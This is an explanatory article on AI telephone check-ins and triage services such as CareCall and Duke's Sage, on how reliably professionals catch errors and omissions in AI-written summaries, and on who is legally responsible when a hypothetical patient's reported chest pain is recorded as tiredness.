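After each call, CareCall's software rated five aspects of the client's life (meals, sleep, general health, going out and exercise) as positive, negative or unknown. It raised an emergency alert for problems such as chest pain or difficulty breathing. Operators, who each looked after 20 to 28 clients, listened to recordings, rang clients who seemed to have a problem, and reported anything serious to the municipality.

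The operators liked CareCall. One said that ringing 26 people herself twice a week to ask the same questions would be exhausting. Another compared it to a patrol that goes ahead and tells the others how things are. Because the conversations were open-ended, operators also got a sense from the recordings of who had friends and work and who spent most of the day in bed. Two operators learned from the calls that clients had been in hospital, and rang to ask why.

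The clients also valued the calls, and some felt they were less of a burden when talking to a machine. One had felt sorry for an official who rang at the weekend, presumably because she hadn't had time during the week.

But clients asked for things that CareCall couldn't provide. They wanted lunch deliveries, repairs to a fridge or a fan, and somebody to go with them to the doctor. One kept saying that he was ill and short of money, and asked to talk to a person who could help, but the system could only suggest that he see a doctor.

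The response to a client's request depended on who monitored the calls. In some municipalities, welfare officers did so themselves, and they arranged free lunches for a client who had asked. The Seoul operators could only sympathise and pass the request on. The developers worried about giving officials extra work and wanted to keep the system for check-ups. This distinction must be hard for clients to see, because someone who tells the council's telephone service that he can't afford a doctor will reasonably think the council now knows.

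Clients also wanted CareCall to call an ambulance if they collapsed or had a stroke. The developers refused because they didn't trust the software to detect every emergency, and missing even one would break the promise. Emergency alerts therefore had to wait for an operator, and the Seoul operators worked 16 hours a week.

The "unknown" rating is also a problem, because the software has little to rate when a client doesn't say much, and a busy operator will look at the negative ratings first. One operator said she mostly monitored the people she was already worried about. That is a sensible use of her time, but a client who seemed fine in the first month could get worse without anyone listening closely.

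CareCall's replies could sometimes discourage a client from saying more. A developer explained that if someone complained of being forgetful, CareCall might reply that it happens and that it forgets things too. This would comfort most people, but for someone with early dementia it cuts off a topic that a social worker would want to discuss.

The study probably makes CareCall look better than it was for the average client. The workshops included only people who had missed no more than a week of calls, and two of the four researchers worked for the Naver companies that make CareCall. Most of the Seoul clients still got regular calls from human officials, so CareCall was not their only channel.

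A randomised trial could show whether such calls help. The Korean trial in the ISRCTN registry enrolled 400 people to test a different system, from SK Telecom. The registry entry lists no results yet, and the researchers plan to publish them by March 2027. They are mainly measuring loneliness. They also ask clients how safe they feel, but the answers won't show how many problems the calls found or missed.

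The trial excluded people who have difficulty communicating because of cognitive impairment, psychiatric illness or language. All participants kept their usual home visits and telephone checks. A good result would therefore support AI calls as an addition to human contact for people who can hold a conversation.

### Duke's cancer line

Cancer clinics in the United States are now using AI to answer calls that can be much more urgent. Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is introducing Sage, an AI voice agent from Ellipsis Health, on the telephone line to its triage nurses, who decide how quickly each patient needs help. Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to a triage nurse by nearly two-thirds, and that the agent will now cover all eight of Duke's sites.

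Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* that the share of calls going straight to triage nurses fell from 75% before the pilot to 26% afterwards, and that Duke expects to save 7,200 hours of staff time a year.

A good argument for doing this is that patients with urgent symptoms could get through faster if routine calls went elsewhere. A nurse who is rescheduling a scan can't talk to someone with a bad reaction to chemotherapy. According to an Amazon executive whom Kayser quotes, health systems say that up to 60% of patients' calls are about routine matters such as appointments and repeat prescriptions.

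However, the pilot's published figures measure where calls went and how much time the nurses might save, not whether the right calls reached the nurses. As Yesil points out, a slight fever can signal a life-threatening infection in someone having chemotherapy. A patient might mention it in passing while ringing about an appointment, or not mention it because nobody asked. If Sage treated that call as routine, both of Duke's figures would improve.

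Of every 100 calls, 49 that once went straight to a nurse no longer do. Some of these presumably still reach a nurse, since Sage also collects information for the clinical staff. For those calls, the nurse reads a written account instead of hearing the patient.

Another American service, Reimagine Care, pairs AI-supported triage with nurses trained in cancer care. In *Reimagine Care Pitches a “Travel Desk” for Patients Between Cancer Visits*, Caffrey (2026) describes the service's approach as a sequence: capture the problem, understand it, prioritise it, act on it and document it. Duke's figures mainly concern prioritisation, and they show how many calls the system moved but not how well it chose them.

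Duke could check this by having nurses listen to a random sample of the calls that Sage diverted. The sample would need to be large. If one diverted call in 100 were urgent, a nurse who listened to 50 of them would have a 61% chance of hearing no urgent calls (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). With 300 calls, that chance would fall to about 5%. Listening to 300 calls at five minutes each would take 25 of the 7,200 hours that Duke expects to save.

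## Checking by a professional who sees only the output

A nurse who listens to the calls that Sage diverted can find out what the software missed, because she hears the patient. Most services rely on a lighter check, in which a professional reads what the AI system has written, corrects anything that looks wrong and approves it. Beam, which makes Magic Notes, says social workers have to check, edit and approve every summary before it is saved. Requiring approval doesn't ensure that anyone reads the text first, and even a careful reader needs something to compare it with.

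### Three kinds of review

A reviewer can compare a summary with her memory of the meeting, with a recording or transcript, or with nothing at all:

| What the reviewer has | Something invented | Something left out | A question nobody asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her memory of the meeting | Probably looks wrong to her | Found if she remembers it | Found if she thinks back |
| A recording or transcript | Found by looking for the passage | Found by going through the conversation | Found by going through the conversation |
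| Only the text | Found if it is implausible or contradicts something she knows | Not found | Not found |

When an AI system is the only channel, the professional has no memory of the conversation because they weren't part of it. A recording helps only if the service keeps it and somebody has time to play it. CareCall's operators in Seoul could listen to their clients' calls, but a worker with 2,000 clients, as in Izumo, will have to rely on the text for most of them.

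### Why the text can't show what is missing

Suppose a report of a welfare call doesn't mention low mood. The client may have said her mood was fine, the system may never have asked, or she may have said she cried every evening and the system left it out. The report looks the same in each case, so the professional can't tell which happened by reading it more carefully.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 clients have low mood, and the reports mention it for 50 of them and for no one else. Of the 950 clients whose reports don't mention low mood, 50 (about 5%) have it. A professional reading these reports can tell that these clients are less likely than average to have low mood, but not which 50 to ring.

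Information theory has a general result about this, the *data processing inequality*. Let X be the client's state, Y the record of the conversation and Z the summary. If the software writes Z using only Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A text derived from a record can't contain more information about the client than the record does. A better model may lose less of that information but can't add any. It can still correct a misheard drug name if the rest of the transcript shows which drug the client meant, because the record already contains that information. If the model fills a gap with what is true of most clients, the summary will read better, but the addition is a guess about this client.

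A summary can still be more useful than the full record to a reader with only five minutes. The inequality limits only the information in the text, and the reader may know other things about the client. A nurse who saw bruises on Jean's arm last week would doubt a report of "No falls".

*Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) shows how far a professional's own knowledge helps in checking AI drafts. Two doctors at an American medical centre judged 201 AI-drafted replies to patients, with access to each patient's message but no medical records. They found drafts that were wrong about how clinics worked, presumably because they knew their own clinics, but they had to assume that the medication lists and appointments the software had drawn on were correct.

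A better form would help with part of the problem. If the software had to enter "asked and denied" or "not asked" under each heading, the worker could at least call the clients who hadn't been asked. But the form wouldn't reliably show what the software had cut, since the same software would fill it in. The software might also record a denial the client never made, as with the black stools.

### Doctors who could check and still missed errors

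Reviewers also miss many errors when they have something to check the output against. In a second 2025 study, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to respond to 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, either false statements or potentially harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of these four drafts on average, and only one physician addressed the errors in all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

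*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Since they missed the errors in about 67% of the drafts, they must have edited roughly another quarter and left the error in. Those edits would mislead a manager who counted edits as proof of careful checking.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that these physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This may be because they had the patient's message next to the draft and could notice if the reply ignored part of it. A care worker who has only a report of a call can't compare it with the call itself.

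The study was a small simulation, and doctors might take more care with real patients. It also had no comparison group of doctors writing replies without drafts, so it can't show whether the drafts made care worse. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, and a doctor who saw errors less often might be even less alert to them.

Other studies show that review can work well. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts of discharge notes, one of which described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions, but 58% of the notes the physicians had written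 without AI for the same cases left out the same items, so the omissions may not have mattered much.

### When the draft changes the reader's mind

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. A reader with this bias may miss an error even when she can see the evidence.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, seeing both the image and a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the AI rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

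A system that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long, so these figures don't predict the error rate in a real clinic. The ratings were also simple categories, and the review found no study that directly tested whether a language model's fluent prose makes the bias stronger.

Evidence from written drafts supports the same conclusion, though. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024), Chen, Guevara and colleagues had six cancer doctors answer simulated patient messages themselves and then edit replies drafted by GPT-4. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited replies resembled the drafts in content and differed significantly from what the doctors had written unaided.

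The drafts contained more education and self-care advice but were less likely to include advice to come in. The doctors judged that 7.1% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and that one posed a risk of death, mostly because the drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was.

Editing the drafts also raised the doctors' agreement with one another on content, from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.52. This may be an improvement, since a patient's advice shouldn't depend on which doctor opens the message. But a second opinion is worth less if both professionals started from the same draft. For example, if two social workers read the same AI report and agree that a client is fine, both are relying on a single account of her.

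*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in live trials used few AI-drafted replies and edited nearly all of those they used. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and needless detail can add to doctors' editing. But at a hospital described in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, physicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its wording. The main decision may be whether to use a draft at all, and clinicians may edit fairly lightly after that.

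Meeting the patient may protect against the bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians had help from an AI system before they saw the patient, whom they could then question and examine themselves. The researchers couldn't reliably tell these physicians' notes from those of physicians without the AI's help, and concluded that the physicians who had it hadn't simply adopted the AI's content. Their test could have missed a subtler influence.

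Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI for documentation at least weekly. These users said they checked 70% of the AI's output line by line on average, and 64% had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more checked less. Because the survey was taken at one time, it can't show whether they had good reason to check less or trusted the tools because they had checked too little to find the errors.

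Newer models may make this problem worse by writing better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing where each reply came from. Drafts from the record system Epic averaged 2.95 out of 5, while drafts from systems built on two newer models averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also thought the newer drafts would need much less editing. Fewer mistakes are better for patients, but a clinician who hasn't found one for a month will probably read the next draft less closely.

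### Aids to checking

Some designs link each statement in a summary to the moment in the recording that it came from, so a care worker who reads "sleeping badly" can click on it and hear how the client said it. This should make invented statements much easier to catch, because their links would lead to nothing relevant. It does little for omissions, because a remark that the software left out has no link in the summary. A player that highlighted the parts of the call not used in the summary might help more with omissions.

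The software could also mark uncertainty by flagging words it may have misheard and keeping the client's own "I think" or "it might have been". People drop such doubts from notes too. Fox and his co-authors found this was a common fault when they compared clinicians' reference notes with the transcripts. For example, a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. But the software's marks need to be fairly rare and usually right, or they will cause alert fatigue.

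A service can also have a second AI model check the first one's note against the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, whose lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems, tested eight designs for such a checker on notes with one known error each. When the error was something added or altered, the checkers scored the flawed note lower than a correct version in 79% to 94% of cases. For omissions, they did so in 50% to 63% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. According to the researchers, this is because the question "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to examine.

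Results improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the good notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

If 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission, close to the rate in the researchers' study of commercial products, the two versions would perform like this:

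| | Cautious version | More sensitive version |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions that it flags | 37 | 55 |
| Notes with omissions that it misses | 113 | 95 |
| Good notes that it flags | 23 | 53 |

Either would be worth having, because at least half the flags would be real and a person could quickly check each one against the transcript. Most omissions would still get through, though. The settings also didn't carry over directly from the test notes to real products' notes, so a service would have to tune the checker on its own notes. A checker that works from the transcript also can't find anything the speech recogniser dropped.

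The fullest test of a person checking an AI interview comes from Google (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). An AI system held text interviews with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, then wrote a note with a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. Experienced physicians reviewed each note alongside the full transcript. The review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

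The physicians were better at removing false statements than at improving a diagnosis the AI system had already made. They consistently corrected invented content, but their edits failed to improve the quality of the diagnosis in 56 of the 60 scenarios, including 13 in which they made it worse. The AI system had usually got the diagnosis right, which left little room for improvement, and the researchers suspect that the physicians and the independent raters sometimes wanted different things from a note.

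The transcript also had gaps. The AI system covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenario writers thought worth asking about, which was more than the human interviewers covered. A physician who read the transcript could see that a question was missing but couldn't ask it herself. She could only request a follow-up consultation. In interviews afterwards, the physicians said they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly.

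### What carers think a check means

People trust an AI summary much more if they hear that a person has checked it. Meers and colleagues recruited 1,127 carers in England and analysed answers from 1,102. Each carer read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during an hour-long care assessment at home. In one version, the social worker typed notes. In the others, the social worker used an AI summary, either after checking and correcting it or without checking it.

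The table gives the percentage of carers who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed:

| The process... | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| treated Alex as a person | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
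| gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

On six of the survey's nine measures, carers' average ratings for the checked summary didn't differ significantly from those for typed notes. The checked summary was still rated worse on the other three: privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only the information needed.

The check in the story deserves much of this trust. The social worker had spent an hour with Alex, had seen the tears, and checked that the summary matched what they had discussed. Real checks are less consistent. The Romanian staff admitted to skipping nearly a third of theirs, whereas the carers were judging a story in which the check had taken place.

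The survey doesn't cover a service in which an AI system interviews Alex by telephone and a social worker approves the result. The council could truthfully say that a social worker reviews every summary, but many carers would probably picture someone who had met Alex. One carer wanted the social worker to make the decision because "they were there visualising the person". The council would be clearer if it said what the reviewer compares the summary with.

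Some carers also wanted the person assessed to get a copy and a chance to correct it. When an AI system is the only channel, the client may be the only person who remembers what she said, so she could find omissions that no professional could. This check would work less well for someone who has dementia or is afraid to contradict the council. Google's system does something similar at the end of the interview, when it gives the patient a summary to confirm. But it writes the physician's note afterwards, so the physician reads a different text from the one the patient confirmed.

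## Who is responsible when a message is lost or altered

A professional who approves an AI summary vouches for all of it, including the parts she had no way of checking. Suppose a GP surgery uses an AI system to phone its frail older patients every week. One patient, Frank, is 79, lives alone and has slurred his words since a small stroke. On Tuesday he tells the AI caller that he has had a pain in his chest since Sunday and that it's wearing him out. The AI records this as "feeling tired". Dawn, the practice nurse, reads the summary the next day along with 60 others and approves it, and nobody rings Frank back. On Friday he has a heart attack. He survives, but his heart is badly damaged.

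### What each party owed Frank

A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm. In England, a surgery owes its patients a duty of care that extends beyond doctors' and nurses' decisions. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a man with a head injury left an emergency department after 19 minutes because the receptionist had told him he would wait four or five hours. A nurse would have assessed him within about half an hour. He suffered permanent brain damage, and the Supreme Court held the trust liable for the misleading answer, although the receptionist had no clinical role. So Frank's surgery probably couldn't avoid liability by arguing that its AI caller only does administration.

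*Breach* means falling below the standard of a reasonably competent person or organisation in the same role. Dawn owed Frank a competent reading of what reached her. A court would ask what a careful nurse would have done after reading "feeling tired" about a 79-year-old who has had a stroke. Some nurses would have rung him. But if a third of that day's reports were much the same, approving this one may have been reasonable.

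The surgery owed him more, because it chose the system and decided how much time Dawn had. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that speech impairments can make transcripts less accurate. It tells organisations to audit the output and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The guidance is for AI note-takers, not AI callers, but a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful surgery does. A surgery that had never tested its system on slurred speech would struggle to justify that.

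The same guidance calls liability for AI "largely uncharted", with little case law. If nobody can establish which party is liable, or the supplier has too little cover, the claim may fall to the trust or practice because its duty to the patient is *non-delegable*. It remains responsible even when it pays someone else to do the work. It can still try to recover the money from the supplier, so NHS England urges organisations to settle this in the contract.

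Suing the surgery would be much simpler for Frank than suing the supplier or a regulator. He has no contract with the supplier and would have to show that the supplier itself was negligent, perhaps because it knew about errors with slurred speech and told nobody. It is unsettled whether Britain's 1987 product liability law covers software sold without a physical product. Regulators owe their duties mainly to the public as a whole, and English courts rarely order one to compensate an individual.

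Frank's claim would be harder to win if a council had made the call, because English courts don't hold a council liable merely for having the power to help someone. He would have to show that the council had taken on responsibility for him, for instance by promising that staff would act on anything worrying he said.

### What Frank would have to prove

Frank has to prove *causation* as well as duty and breach, which means showing that he would probably have avoided the damage to his heart if the surgery had done its job. A nurse who read "chest pain" would almost certainly have sent him to hospital, so the argument would be about whether treatment on Wednesday would have prevented the damage.

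The court needs only to find this more likely than not, but the rule is all or nothing. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay cut his chance of surviving cancer for ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three to two because, even with prompt treatment, he would probably not have survived that long. If a heart specialist says that prompt treatment prevents the damage in seven out of ten patients like Frank, he can recover full compensation for it. If the figure is four out of ten, he gets nothing for his heart, however bad the mistake was.

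Welfare calls are meant to protect frail clients, but the frailer a client is, the more easily a defendant can argue that she would have come to harm anyway.

Frank first has to prove that he mentioned his chest. Suppose the supplier deletes recordings after 30 days, and his daughter first asks for the recording after six weeks, when he comes home. The only evidence left is the written note, which Dawn approved, and Frank's memory of the call. Judges tend to trust notes made at the time over later memories. That is usually sensible, but here the note's accuracy is in dispute. If Frank had dementia or had died, there might be no evidence against it.

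The courts can help a claimant when the defendant's own failure caused the gap in the evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a shipping company had failed in its duty to measure noise on board, and a worker's widow claimed for his hearing loss. The Court of Appeal said the company couldn't benefit from the lack of measurements. Frank's surgery has a better defence than the shipping company did. It could present the deletion as good practice, because data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

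NHS England tells buyers to ask how long a product keeps the audio, the transcript and the final text. A surgery could also suspend deletion whenever a client dies or goes into hospital soon after a call. This would keep a few sensitive recordings for longer, but it would preserve the ones that matter most in a dispute.

The missing recording hurts Dawn too. It was her best evidence that the software had changed Frank's words before she saw them.

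### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person who works with an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. The title compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the system and the people who designed and bought it.

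One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by switching off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the operators did this mainly because their instruments were misleading. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

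Dawn's position is similar. She made the last decision before Frank came to harm, and an investigator who looked only at the record would see a nurse approving a report of tiredness in a man about to have a heart attack. The record wouldn't show the surgery's choice of software or the supplier's handling of slurred speech.

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that social workers who use AI note-takers already "assume full responsibility" for the tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. The British Association of Social Workers' *Generative AI and Social Work Practice Guidance* (2025) ties checking AI output to social workers' ethical duty to keep accurate records. The association says that social workers are ultimately accountable, and that their liability increases if they use AI on a personal device without their employer's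 permission, according to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*.

Training and guidance for frontline workers haven't kept up with the use of AI. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* notes that there is no national framework for using AI in practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute researchers say employers and policymakers aren't fully mitigating the risks, so frontline workers have to deal with them alone.

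Elish's idea fits some of these cases better than others. According to Professional Social Work, one social worker told the researchers that a child's file contained wrong names and a conversation about somebody's cat because a colleague had "not really proofread it properly". That colleague had the draft and had presumably been at the meeting, so it seems fair to hold them responsible. It would be less fair if their manager had doubled their visits and left them five minutes for each note.

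Most of the warnings about discipline describe what could happen. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) says that a professional who fails to check AI output risks referral to a regulator, disciplinary action and possibly a negligence claim. The Ada Lovelace Institute says social workers "could face" professional or legal repercussions. The London hospital did dismiss three people after staff relied on a switched-off Oxevision camera, but that case concerned patient monitoring. Those staff had more control than Dawn because they could have looked in on the patient.

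Dawn probably wouldn't have to pay Frank herself. Employers are normally liable for their staff's negligence, and a state-backed scheme covers NHS general practice. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS, has published guidance on how its schemes apply to AI. Dawn could still lose her job or her registration as a nurse, which no indemnity scheme can restore.

### The case for holding the professional responsible

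Many professionals accept the responsibility. In *When AI Writes Back* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 21 American physicians discussed a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. Most had no ethical objection as long as a physician reviewed each draft, and many thought the physician would be responsible for any ethical failure. One compared approving a draft to signing off on a reply from a nurse or a trainee.

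There are good reasons to hold the professional responsible. She can ring the client, which the supplier can't sensibly do. She is also more likely to read messages carefully if she has to answer for mistakes. And a client who has been harmed needs to know who is responsible, because otherwise a surgery and two software companies might each blame the others.

The comparison with a trainee is limited, though. A doctor can ask a trainee what the patient actually said, and learns over time which trainees to watch. Dawn can't question the software, and an update might suddenly change its faults. One of the physicians also worried that overworked medical assistants would just "point and click", and making them responsible for what they send won't give them more time to read it.

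It seems reasonable to hold professionals responsible for what they could have noticed, and the organisation for what they couldn't. A social worker who attended a visit should answer for leaving an invented suicide risk in her notes. Dawn should answer for ignoring the words "chest pain" if they reach her. If they don't, responsibility should lie mainly with the surgery, which could have tested the system, and with the supplier, which could have improved it.

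### When a tool counts as administrative

In July 2026 the MHRA, Britain's medical device regulator, made this division of responsibility more important. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) says that an AI note-taker is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to summarise a conversation for a clinician to review. Classification depends largely on the maker's stated purpose. In one of the MHRA's examples, a product with identical functions is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer does not exempt a product if its maker makes medical claims about it elsewhere.

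NHS England had previously been stricter. In a June 2025 notice, as summarised by SSLMCs, it said that any tool that summarised consultations needed at least Class I medical device status, the lowest class. Few tools seem to have had this status. According to *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, it was claimed for only nine of 118 AI note-takers reviewed in November 2025.

The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that a system which chooses what goes into a summary is already making judgements that affect care. It expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts. Doctors also object to having to judge the accuracy of products they were not trained to assess, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) describes the guidance as a clarification of existing rules. Both views are fair, because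 the MHRA may not have changed its approach, but the NHS has stopped requiring a safeguard.

Suppliers of digital health products still have to meet a clinical safety standard, whether or not the product is a medical device. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, tells NHS boards to make sure lines of accountability are clear. It also says that users remain responsible for checking AI output before anyone relies on it for care.

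Frank's caller doesn't fit neatly into the MHRA's examples. The administrative note-taker records a conversation that a clinician took part in, but no clinician heard Frank. Another example, which does count as a device, saves its notes without review and orders tests by itself. Frank's caller does neither, but its wording determined whether anyone rang him.

Some existing products are similarly hard to classify. X-on's *Key Workflow Agent information* describes an AI agent that collects patients' symptoms and medical history for GP surgeries. Its maker has registered it as a Class I device, under a product code for patient-administration software. QuantumLoop Technologies' *EMMA AI*, a listing on a government marketplace, advertises "digital patient triage". MHRA's *Appendix 1 symptom checkers* lists "triage" among the words that may indicate diagnostic software. The word suggests that Emma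 does more than take messages, though it doesn't settle the system's regulatory status on its own.

*The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in the United States, where the veterans' health service likened its chatbots to search engines but its inspector general found them drafting clinical notes without the safeguards for high-impact AI. The service's patient safety reports also had no category for AI.

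Neither a surgery nor a regulator can correct errors it never finds out about. The MHRA received just five reports about AI voice tools in the 12 months to the beginning of May, according to Patient Safety Learning. Given the error rates in tests of these tools, the low number probably reflects underreporting more than safety. Manufacturers must report serious incidents involving medical devices, but that duty doesn't cover software that isn't a medical device. Even if Dawn learned what had happened to Frank, she might not know whom to tell.

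### Which rules would have helped Frank

Several laws and standards are relevant to a case like this, but each covers only part of it. The table sets Frank's case in each place in turn.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it would have done for Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible Information Standard (England) | In force, revised in 2025 | Required the surgery to record his speech difficulty and offer contact methods he could use |
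| Equality Act 2010 (Britain) | In force | Required reasonable adjustments at the surgery's expense, perhaps a human caller |
| NHS England's note-taker guidance | Third version, updated to match the MHRA's guidance | Set a useful standard of care, though not one written for AI callers |
| Federal rule on translation in health care (US) | Issued in 2024 | Nothing, unless software had to translate what he said |
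| Assembly Bill 3030 (California) | In force since January 2025 | Required the caller to say that it was AI and how to reach a person |
| AI therapy law (Illinois) | In force since August 2025 | Nothing, because a check-up call isn't therapy |
| High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | Postponed | Nothing yet |

The Accessible Information Standard comes closest to addressing Frank's problem. NHS England's *Accessible Information Standard requirements* obliges services to identify, record, flag, share, meet and review the communication needs of people with a disability, impairment or sensory loss, including aphasia. Organisations that contract for new record or administration systems must also write the standard into the contract. If the surgery already knew about Frank's speech difficulties, it would have to explain why it let software phone him every week.

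However, breaking the standard doesn't by itself entitle a patient to compensation. Frank could use the breach as evidence of carelessness, or bring a separate disability discrimination claim under the Equality Act, usually within six months. The standard also wouldn't cover someone whose only difficulty was speaking little English. It clearly covered the stroke patient whom Emma couldn't understand, but she still left her surgery. According to The Next Web, the local NHS board says each practice decides whether to use AI receptionists.

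The US translation rule, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, or when accuracy is essential. This review could catch a translation that turned chest pain into tiredness, but the rule doesn't apply when an AI system makes the same change to a message that stays in English.

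California's law requires a notice on AI-generated messages to patients about clinical matters, unless a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed them. The exemption seems sensible, since patients would soon ignore a notice that appeared on every checked letter. But it assumes that the review is effective, and physicians who review AI drafts can miss most of the errors. A live AI call can't qualify, because nobody reviews the words before the patient hears them. The law doesn't cover appointment reminders and other administrative messages.

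Illinois prohibits AI systems from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions. Therapists there may still use AI for support tasks, but they need a client's written consent before using it to record or transcribe a session. Lloyd (2026) points out in *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits* that a chatbot is not accountable to any licensing board, supervisor or code of ethics. An AI system that tries to comfort a lonely man on a welfare call may come close to providing therapy, even if no one intended it to.

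The EU's AI Act treats emergency patient triage as high-risk and requires testing, logging and human oversight. A booking line has no such duties, even if a patient mentions chest pain. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The logging duty could have especially helped Frank, since a log might have shown where his words changed.

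### Knowing, agreeing and correcting

NHS England tells organisations to explain an AI note-taker to patients before it processes their information, and to give them a chance to object. The explanation can cover what the system records, what it produces and who will use the result. Frank might have agreed to all of that, but he should also have been told that Dawn would see only a short summary. He might then have rung the surgery himself.

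Some of the American physicians thought a disclaimer on the message told patients enough, while others wanted patients to consent. One psychiatrist sometimes removed the disclaimer, or avoided AI drafts, for patients with "technology paranoia". Removing the disclaimer may have spared a few patients some anxiety, but it hid the use of AI from those who would probably have minded most.

UK data protection law also gives people rights when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The surgery would reply that Dawn decided not to ring Frank. The legal strength of that reply may depend on whether she gave the report real thought or approved it in two seconds.

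People can also ask an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data. Frank could use this right only if he had seen the words "feeling tired", and he had no reason to ask for them. Without the recording, the surgery might refuse to change the entry and instead add a note that he disputes it, which would at least warn the next reader. If the surgery had read the summary back to him at the end of the call, he could have corrected it in time.

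Few decisions offer guidance. The Oxevision inquests dealt with missed observations, not altered messages. HSSIB's safety investigation, *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, is examining how AI note-takers may harm patients and who is accountable for their safety, but HSSIB doesn't expect to report until summer 2027.

In April 2026 the parliamentary ombudsman, who handles complaints about the NHS, partly upheld a complaint about the Oxevision camera system from Miss B, a former mental health patient in Essex (Williamson, 2026, *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*). The trust hadn't sought her consent to the camera, told her enough about it or turned it off when she asked. Its records also weren't good enough to explain how it used the system in her care. The ombudsman found that the camera had made her anxiety and fear worse, and told the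 trust to pay her £925. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, is investigating the manufacturer.

Frank could go to the ombudsman too, once the surgery had answered his complaint. He wouldn't need a lawyer, and the surgery's poor records could count against it, as the trust's did. But a payment of that size wouldn't cover a month of the care he now needs.

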